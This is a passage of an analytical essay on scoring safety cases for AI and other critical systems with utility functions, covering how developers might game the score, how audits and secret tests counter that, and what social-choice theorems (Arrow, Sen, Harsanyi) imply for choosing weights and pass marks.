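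Barrett and colleagues suggest that the most realistic aim may be *intersubjectivity*, in which parties such as the developer and the regulator share a very detailed understanding of the risks and of how rigorously the developer has tried to reduce them. This is close to what Douglas calls interactive objectivity, in which people argue with one another to find the sources of their disagreements.

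A written function can help people find where they disagree. Suppose a developer and a regulator both apply the deployment rule, and agree on 99.5% confidence in the top claim, a possible loss of $1,000 million and a benefit of $1 million. The developer thinks a false claim would lead to the loss one time in ten. That makes the expected loss $0.5 million, which is less than the benefit, so the developer wants to deploy. The regulator thinks it would happen three times in ten, which makes the expected loss $1.5 million, and refuses. Without the function, they might have spent months discussing the evidence for the top claim, when they disagree about how likely the loss is if that claim is false.

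Douglas warns that like-minded people may agree because they have the same bias, and a regulator that depends on the developer's explanations could easily adopt the developer's assumptions. Barrett and colleagues report that UK regulators at a workshop on AI described a shortage of technical experts. The researchers therefore want executives to see both the confidence figure and how far reviewers with different incentives agree.

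### Challenger and the Bay of Pigs

Bloomfield and Rushby use two historical disasters to illustrate the arguments for and against numbers. Before the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, people had read "fair chance" differently. In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch. Engineers had been seriously worried that its O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, would not work properly in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty and ignored the probability of catastrophic failure.

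The Bay of Pigs is a good argument for stating probabilities as numbers. If one reader takes "fair chance" to mean 30% and another takes it to mean 60%, they may approve the same plan for incompatible reasons, or disagree without knowing why. A number would have removed this ambiguity, but it would not have made the estimate correct. An overly optimistic planner could still have written 60% and misled every reader.

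Challenger illustrates the opposite danger. The managers had precise figures that did not reflect what the engineers feared about that launch. A utility function would have used the same figures and might have made the decision look more rigorous. Under Assurance 2.0, the engineers' concern would have been an open defeater, which would have blocked the case. But managers under pressure to launch could still have classified it as a negligible residual doubt.

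According to Bloomfield and Rushby, nobody used a utility function in either decision, so neither example tests one. Both are famous because they ended badly, so they don't show how often words or numbers lead to good decisions. They do support two compatible precautions: assessors should state their estimates as numbers, and anyone with a serious objection should be able to stop the calculation without first quantifying the objection.

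### Gaming the function

A developer that knows the function also knows what will raise the score. It might make the system safer, or it might only improve the function's inputs, for example by adding trivial defeaters and then resolving them. This need not involve deliberate deception. Barrett and colleagues describe safety cases as motivated reasoning, because the people who write them want to reach a particular conclusion. Confirmation bias could lead them to test a model on tasks less likely to reveal a dangerous capability.

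The choice of tests can matter a great deal. Suppose a harmless model never shows the capability, while a dangerous one fails to show it on 20% of tests. If the developer chooses one test in advance and the model does not show the capability, that result is five times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, so an undecided assessor's confidence that the model is harmless should rise from 50% to 83%.

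Now suppose the developer runs five independent tests and reports only the most reassuring result. A dangerous model will show nothing on at least one of them 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The reported result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely with a harmless model as with a dangerous one, so confidence should rise only to 60%. A function that receives only the reported result would treat the two situations alike.

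Better design cannot fully prevent gaming, because the function has to rely on estimates of harm, which a developer can influence. If the score measured actual harm, a developer could raise it only by reducing harm, but nobody can measure the harm a system will do before it is deployed. Unaided judgement can also be gamed, since a developer can learn what persuades a particular reviewer. Publishing the function makes gaming easier to plan, but it also helps auditors work out where to look.

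Barrett and colleagues recommend that people with the opposite motive search for defeaters, starting with the team itself, then colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally outsiders. They compare this to a trial, where the defence and the prosecution are biased in opposite directions. In one example they cite, external reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. A participant attributed this partly to the reviewers' different mindset, as they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe. The comparison works only if the outsiders have enough access and expertise to challenge the developer effectively.

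*Audits* can check the inputs directly. An auditor might ask for a record of every test, including those the developer left out of the safety case. Occasional audits deter gaming only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a developer gains $1 million by exaggerating its score, and an auditor examines one case in five and detects the exaggeration half the time. The chance of being caught is 10%, so a developer that cares only about expected profit will exaggerate unless the penalty is more than $10 million.

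*Withholding some tests* makes it harder for a developer to prepare for the assessment without improving the system. Suppose an auditor publishes 80 of 100 tests of a model's safeguards and keeps 20 secret. If the safeguards pass 95% of the published tests but only 13 of the 20 secret ones, the developer has probably tailored them to the published tests. If the true pass rate were 95% and the results were independent, 13 or fewer passes would occur less than once in 10,000 times. But 17 or fewer would occur about 8% of the time, so 20 secret tests cannot reliably detect slight tailoring.

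Secrecy conflicts with the premise that the procedure is public. An auditor can reduce the conflict by publishing the function and the rules for choosing tests, and keeping only the individual tests secret until after the verdict. Outsiders could then check the whole assessment, but the auditor would need new tests for the next system. Those tests would have to be about as difficult as the old ones, or the two systems' scores would not be comparable.

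## What remains subjective in choosing the function

Before calculating a score, someone has to choose the measures, their scales, a formula, the weights and a pass mark, and decide whose gains and losses count. Evidence can settle only part of each choice. An auditor can check whether a developer left tests out of its safety case, but no audit can show that confidence deserves a weight of 0.5.

### The choices before the calculation

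Whether a measure predicts harm is an empirical question. If records showed that systems with many open defeaters had more accidents than other systems with the same calculated confidence, a company would have a reason to include the number of open defeaters in its function. But no record could show which harms ought to count, for example, whether a function for robotaxis should include taxi drivers' lost income.

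Sometimes the same measure raises both questions. In Abbas's example of the house buyer, maintenance costs matter only as part of the total cost, unless she would be proud of a house that is cheap to maintain. She would then value low maintenance for its own sake and should count it separately. People may want reviewers to agree only because split panels are wrong more often, which could be checked against records. Or they may think that nobody should impose a serious risk on the public while the experts are divided, which is a value judgement.

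A scale with equal steps implies that each step matters equally. For confidence, the deployment rule supports this, because a rise from 60% to 61% removes as much expected loss as a rise from 98% to 99%. For harm, whether equal steps matter equally depends on values, and accident statistics cannot settle it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person both have an expected toll of 0.001 deaths. Someone who considers large disasters especially bad might raise the number of deaths to the power of 1.2, which makes the first risk count about four times as much as the second.

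The form of the function should match the preferences it represents, and analysts can test this by asking people to choose between options. The additive form would not suit Abbas's example of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, since how much peanut butter someone wants depends on how much jelly there is. But interviews only reveal what people prefer, and a company may decide on principle that strong scores should not make up for weak ones. It could then judge each safety case by its lowest score. In the two-case comparison, the cases would tie at 0.60, which is case A's score for defeaters and case B's for expected loss, although the additive function put case A ahead by 0.06.

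Weights and pass marks depend on how people value outcomes. Suppose deployment brings a benefit of $1 million, and a false safety claim leads one time in ten to an accident that kills 100 people. Engineers can try to estimate the chance of an accident and the number of deaths. But the deployment rule requires 98% confidence if the company values preventing a death at $5 million, and 99% if it uses $10 million. Economists can measure how much people pay to reduce their own risk of dying, but whether a company should apply that figure to other people's lives is an ethical question.

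The pass mark also depends on whose interests count. Suppose the developer receives the whole $1 million benefit but would pay only $100 million of the $1,000 million cost of an accident. The chance of an accident if the claim is false is still one in ten.

| Whose gains and losses count | Benefit | Possible loss | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | $1 million | $100 million | More than 90% |
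| Everyone's | $1 million | $1,000 million | More than 99% |
| Those of the people exposed | None | $900 million | No level is enough |

Accountants and lawyers can work out who would pay for an accident, but choosing a row of the table is a value judgement. A developer that sets its own pass mark has a financial reason to choose the first row.

### Adjustments after the formula is fixed

Assurance 2.0 leaves room for judgement even after assessors have chosen a formula. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* lets assessors multiply the calculated confidence at a step by a factor *f*, which reflects how strong the reasoning is. They can use *f* to give credit for the smaller reasoning steps at the stricter levels of DO-178C, which a formula that only multiplies confidence in the premises could miss. Assessors can also override individual results, raising them where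 a strong theory supports the step or lowering them because of residual doubts.

The December 2025 method has new propagation rules but keeps *f* as an "ad-hoc" adjustment. In one example, Bloomfield and Rushby assign a factor of 0.95 to the inference from test coverage to the absence of unreachable code. With 0.8 confidence in the subclaim and 0.9 in the side-claim, confidence in the conclusion is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.684.

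Factors close to 1 can still change a decision. If the calculated confidence is 96% and the pass mark is 95%, a factor of 0.98 lowers the result to 94.1% and the system fails. In a chain of four steps, applying 0.98 at each one lowers 96% to 88.5%. Factors above 1 can produce impossible probabilities, since 1.1 × 95% is 104.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby note that *f* could be a function instead of a constant. This could keep the result below 100%, but someone would have to choose the function's shape.

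In principle, *f* is a factual estimate. If a company had records of 200 inferences of the same kind with true premises, and 190 of them had true conclusions, 0.95 would be a reasonable value. Without such records, assessors have to rely on judgement, and they can see how each value would affect the verdict. A company could limit this freedom by setting *f* to 1 by default, using the same value for similar inferences, and reporting the result with and without adjustments.

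### Shared criteria and different weights

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn described a similar problem in science. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) recounts his argument that scientists can accept the same criteria for a good theory and still rationally choose different theories. Kuhn's five criteria were accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

One source of disagreement is ambiguity in the criteria. Copernicus's astronomy used more economical mathematics than Ptolemy's, but predicting a planet's position took just as much work, so it is unclear which theory was simpler. Okasha suggests splitting simplicity into two criteria, which removes the ambiguity but gives scientists another weight to choose. Assessors who disagree about whether "residual risk" means the expected loss or the worst possible loss could also split it in two, but they too would have another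 weight to choose.

The other source of subjectivity is the weights. One scientist may care more about accuracy and another about simplicity, and Kuhn saw no neutral way to decide between them. Some choices are still irrational, since no sensible rule would prefer a theory that is worse on all five criteria, but many rules that pass this test rank different theories best.

### Arrow's theorem and its conditions

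Kuhn's problem was that there are too many acceptable rules. Okasha asks whether there might be none. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of combining voters' rankings into a group ranking can meet four reasonable conditions when there are at least three options. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter that ranks the theories. If each measure ranks a set of safety cases in the same way, the conditions are:

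- *Unrestricted domain*: the function produces an overall ranking, whatever the rankings on the separate measures.
- *Weak Pareto*: a case that is better than another on every measure ranks above it overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two cases depends only on how each measure orders those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no measure overrides all the others whenever it ranks one case above another.

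Majority voting sometimes fails to produce a ranking. Suppose three cases are ordered X, Y, Z on confidence; Y, Z, X on defeaters; and Z, X, Y on expected loss. X beats Y on two measures, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so no case ranks first.

A points system always produces a ranking, and Kiribati elects politicians with one (Stegenga, 2011, *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*). But it violates independence, because adding a case can reverse the order of two others. Suppose X is better than Y on three measures out of five, and Y is better on the other two. With two points for first place and one for second, X wins by 8 to 7. Now add a case Z that is worse than Y on all five measures, but better than X on the two where Y leads. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, Y beats X by 12 to 11. The earlier comparison of A and B had the same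 fault, since adding a poor third case stretched the scales and reversed their order.

A company choosing only between deploying a system and refusing to deploy it has two options, so the theorem does not apply. But if it can also delay deployment or release the system to a small group first, it has at least three.

Another option is to give up non-dictatorship. In Okasha's example, a strict empiricist always prefers the theory that fits the data better and uses simplicity only to break ties. Okasha objects that data contain errors, so a slightly better fit is not always a good reason to prefer a theory. The same objection applies to safety cases. The veto in Assurance 2.0 puts soundness first, but it cannot rank three cases that are all sound. If confidence were the next criterion, a case with 95.1% confidence would rank above one with 95.0%, even if the first case's expected loss were $50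 million higher.

### What changes when the measures are numerical

Arrow's theorem assumes that only the order of the options on each criterion is available. Amartya Sen showed, as Okasha explains, that replacing these orders with numbers is not enough to avoid his impossibility result. The numbers must also be comparable across voters or, here, across measures. If the confidence scale can be stretched or shifted without changing the others, comparing a gain of 0.2 on confidence with a gain of 0.35 on defeaters is meaningless, and the impossibility remains.

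With comparable numbers, some functions meet all four conditions. One is a weighted sum with fixed scales, provided that no weight is so large that one measure always prevails. The weighted sum violates an extra restriction that Arrow included in his independence condition, which is that the function may use only the order of the options on each measure. Sen dropped this restriction but kept the requirement to ignore third options.

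Probability theory sometimes makes the numbers comparable. Bayesian inference ranks theories by multiplying each theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. The deployment rule likewise needs no weight between doubt and possible loss, but a company has to choose scales and weights to make confidence comparable with the share of resolved defeaters. Okasha concludes that making the numbers comparable avoids Arrow's problem but brings back Kuhn's, because many different functions then meet the conditions.

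Philosophers dispute how serious the problem is. Stegenga's later paper, also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that richer information is not a convincing remedy in science. Bradley's *Rational theory choice* (2013) avoids Okasha's conclusion by taking a more nuanced view of what rationality requires. *Scientific rationality by degrees* (2017) argues that a choice can be rational enough without meeting every condition. A company might similarly accept a points system that sometimes violates independence, as long as it checks whether removing a weak candidate would change the winner.

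### Combining evidence

Stegenga proved a similar theorem about evidence. The theorem matters more for the confidence figure than for the weights. Sources of evidence take the place of voters, and rival hypotheses that of candidates. For a safety case, the sources might be testing, static analysis and operating records, and the hypotheses might be that a system fails less than once in a million demands, more than once in a thousand, or somewhere in between.

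If each source only ranks the hypotheses by how well it supports them, and there are at least two sources and three hypotheses, no method of combining the rankings can meet all four of these conditions: it always produces an overall ranking, it agrees with the sources when they are unanimous, no single source always prevails, and the order of any two hypotheses depends only on how the sources rank those two.

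The theorem does not apply if the method can use degrees of support, such as Good's measure of the weight of evidence. But Stegenga thinks scientists often cannot determine these, because they would have to know how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true. That probability depends on the quality and relevance of the evidence, among other things, and people can weigh these in several equally rational ways. His doubt is reasonable for evidence about whether a company would follow its shutdown protocol under pressure, but less convincing for a count of failures in random tests, where a statistical model gives the probability directly.

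*On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence* (Lehtinen, 2013) objects that combining evidence differs in relevant ways from combining votes, and that the theorem directs attention to the wrong issues. One of Stegenga's own examples shows that unanimity is not always desirable. Two doctors each report giving a patient a different drug. Either report alone makes survival more likely, but both together make death more likely because the drugs are lethal in combination. Reports that two software safeguards are in place could combine in the same way if the safeguards interfere with each other. A good method should therefore sometimes overrule unanimous sources, so it is less worrying that no method can meet all of the theorem's conditions.

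### Combining several people's utilities

Instead of choosing whose interests count, a public body could build a utility function for each party and combine them. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that the result must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities if three assumptions hold:

- each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms;
- the group's preferences satisfy them too;
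- the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is.

The theorem does not fix the weights. Suppose a developer and the residents near its test site have these utilities:

| Option | Developer | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 1 | 0 |
| Deploy after six months of testing | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 1 |

If the developer gets more than about 64% of the weight, deploying now has the highest total. If it gets between a third and about 64%, testing first has the highest total, and if it gets less than a third, never deploying does.

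Equal weights favour testing first here, but that result depends on how each party's utilities are scaled. Doubling all the developer's utilities would represent the same preferences, yet with equal weights, deploying now would then have the highest total. Using a scale from 0 to 1 for both parties assumes that the difference between the best and worst options matters as much to a company that loses a product as to residents who might lose their lives. Someone has to compare what is at stake for each party before the sum is meaningful.

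People can also reject the assumptions. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the second assumption does not allow a preference for fair procedures. Suppose one of two towns must host a dangerous test, and the harm would be equally bad in either. A weighted sum with equal weights gives the same score to choosing the first town outright and to tossing a coin, although many people would consider the coin toss fairer.

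A further difficulty is that the gambles in Harsanyi's theorem have probabilities that everyone agrees on. Suppose a developer and a campaign group both support a trial release. A successful trial is worth 10 to the developer and −30 to the campaigners, and a failed one is worth −30 to the developer and 10 to the campaigners. The developer is 90% sure of success and the campaigners are 90% sure of failure, so each side expects a gain of 6. But the developer has a positive expected gain only if the chance of success is above 75%, and the campaigners only if it is below 25%. No single probability would justify both sides' support, so their agreement is a poor reason to hold the trial.

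### Testing a range of weights

If nobody can show that one set of weights is right, a company can check whether the choice of weights changes which case ranks higher. In the comparison of cases A and B, with the weight on expected loss held at 0.25, case A ranks higher whenever the weight on confidence is above about 0.39. The directors can therefore choose case A without settling their disagreement if their proposals for that weight run from 0.45 to 0.60, but not if they run from 0.30 to 0.60.

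The directors still have to decide which weights are reasonable enough to include. Considering all possible weights and counting how often each case wins would also require a judgment, because whether case A wins most of the time depends on how they count. With the weight on loss held at 0.25, case A wins for 48% of the possible weights on confidence. If all three weights can vary and every combination counts equally, it wins for 60%.

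Checking only the weights also leaves the scales untested. If the confidence scale runs from 85% to 100% instead of from 50% to 100%, case A ranks first whenever the weight on confidence is above about 0.21. A thorough check would also vary the scales, the formula and the choice of measures.

Assessors can test factual assumptions in a similar way. Herd and colleagues varied one assumption in their example from full belief to partial belief (0.6 belief, 0.3 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty) and then to complete disbelief. Confidence in the top claim fell as confidence in the assumption fell. When assessors do not know whether subclaims are correlated, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "what if" exercises, and further investigation if the answer makes a significant difference. Investigation can narrow a range of factual estimates, but if weights differ because people have different values, more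 evidence about the system may not bring the weights closer together.

### Preferring a case that is better on every measure

Some choices need no utility function. Abbas gives the example of an option whose worst possible outcome is better than the best possible outcome of the alternative. Similarly, if one safety case is better on every measure, it ranks higher with any positive weights.

As the number of measures grows, one case is less likely to be better on all of them. If each measure were equally likely to favour either case, independently of the others, one case would be better on every measure 25% of the time with three measures and about 3% of the time with six. In practice, measures of confidence overlap, so the real percentages should be higher.

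The choice of measures can also determine whether the rule applies. For example, case A beats case B on every measure only if the company leaves out the defeater tally.

Even a system that clearly ranks first may not be safe enough to deploy. Holding it back avoids the possible loss but gives up the benefit, so the company still has to make a value judgement to set a pass mark.

### Fixing the function in advance

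Fixing the function in advance stops a company from choosing weights to suit a favoured case, but the company still makes the value judgement and may already know roughly what the results will be. If its next system is likely to have high confidence and many open defeaters, it can give defeaters a low weight before anyone calculates a score. The commitment is more credible if the people choosing the weights do not know which systems will be scored, or if competing developers have to use the same function.

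The company also needs a rule for changing the function when someone finds a hazard the function omits. The company could publish the reason for the change and recalculate its past scores. Outsiders could then see whether the change favored the system under review and which earlier verdicts it would have reversed.

### Letting a public body set the pass mark

Civil aviation regulators publish targets for how rarely serious failures may occur, and the levels of DO-178C correspond to different targets. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, level A is suitable where the probability of failure must be no more than one in a billion, and level D is enough where it may be as high as one in a thousand. Barrett and colleagues observed in 2025 that frontier AI had no such standard, so developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough.

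Public targets still need interpretation. US regulators describe the one-in-a-billion figure as "an aid to engineering judgment". Their basic requirement is that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 90% confidence in the absence of critical faults might meet this requirement but leave the exact threshold open.

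They also point out that if regulators approve ten aircraft types at 90% confidence, they should expect one to have a critical fault. If the types are independent, the chance that at least one has such a fault is 65%. To reduce this to 10%, regulators would need about 99% confidence in each. Confidence of 90% might therefore satisfy a manufacturer that considers only its own aircraft but not a regulator responsible for all ten. This is a good argument for setting pass marks publicly, although someone still has to decide whether 10% is acceptable.

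A public body can also be biased. Bloomfield and Rushby describe oversight by the US Federal Aviation Administration before the Boeing 737 Max crashes as weak and possibly captured. Publishing a pass mark does little to constrain developers who can choose the factor *f* themselves. A developer with a calculated confidence of 94% needs a factor of only 1.011 to reach a pass mark of 95%.

### Keeping facts and values apart

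Abbas sets out separate rules for assigning probabilities to outcomes and for expressing preferences between them. An organisation could divide the work the same way. Engineers would estimate the chance of an accident and the number of people it would harm, and a public panel would decide how much preventing that harm is worth. Critics could then challenge an estimate without reopening the debate about values.

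This division also makes it easier to avoid counting caution twice. Suppose deployment has a benefit of $1.5 million, and the engineers' honest estimate of the expected loss is $0.5 million. If the engineers double their doubt to be safe, the expected loss becomes $1 million and the system still passes. The result is the same if only the panel is cautious and doubles the value of the possible loss because it considers accidents especially bad. But if the panel does this without knowing that the engineers have already doubled their doubt, the expected loss becomes $2 million and the system fails.

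The separation is hard to maintain when engineers choose between methods. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a claim has five subclaims and a side-claim, each with 90% confidence. The product rule gives 53% confidence in the claim, and the sum of doubts gives 40% confidence. The choice between them is partly factual, but if nobody knows whether the subclaims are independent, it also depends on how bad it would be to overestimate confidence. The engineers could report both figures and let the panel decide how cautious to be.
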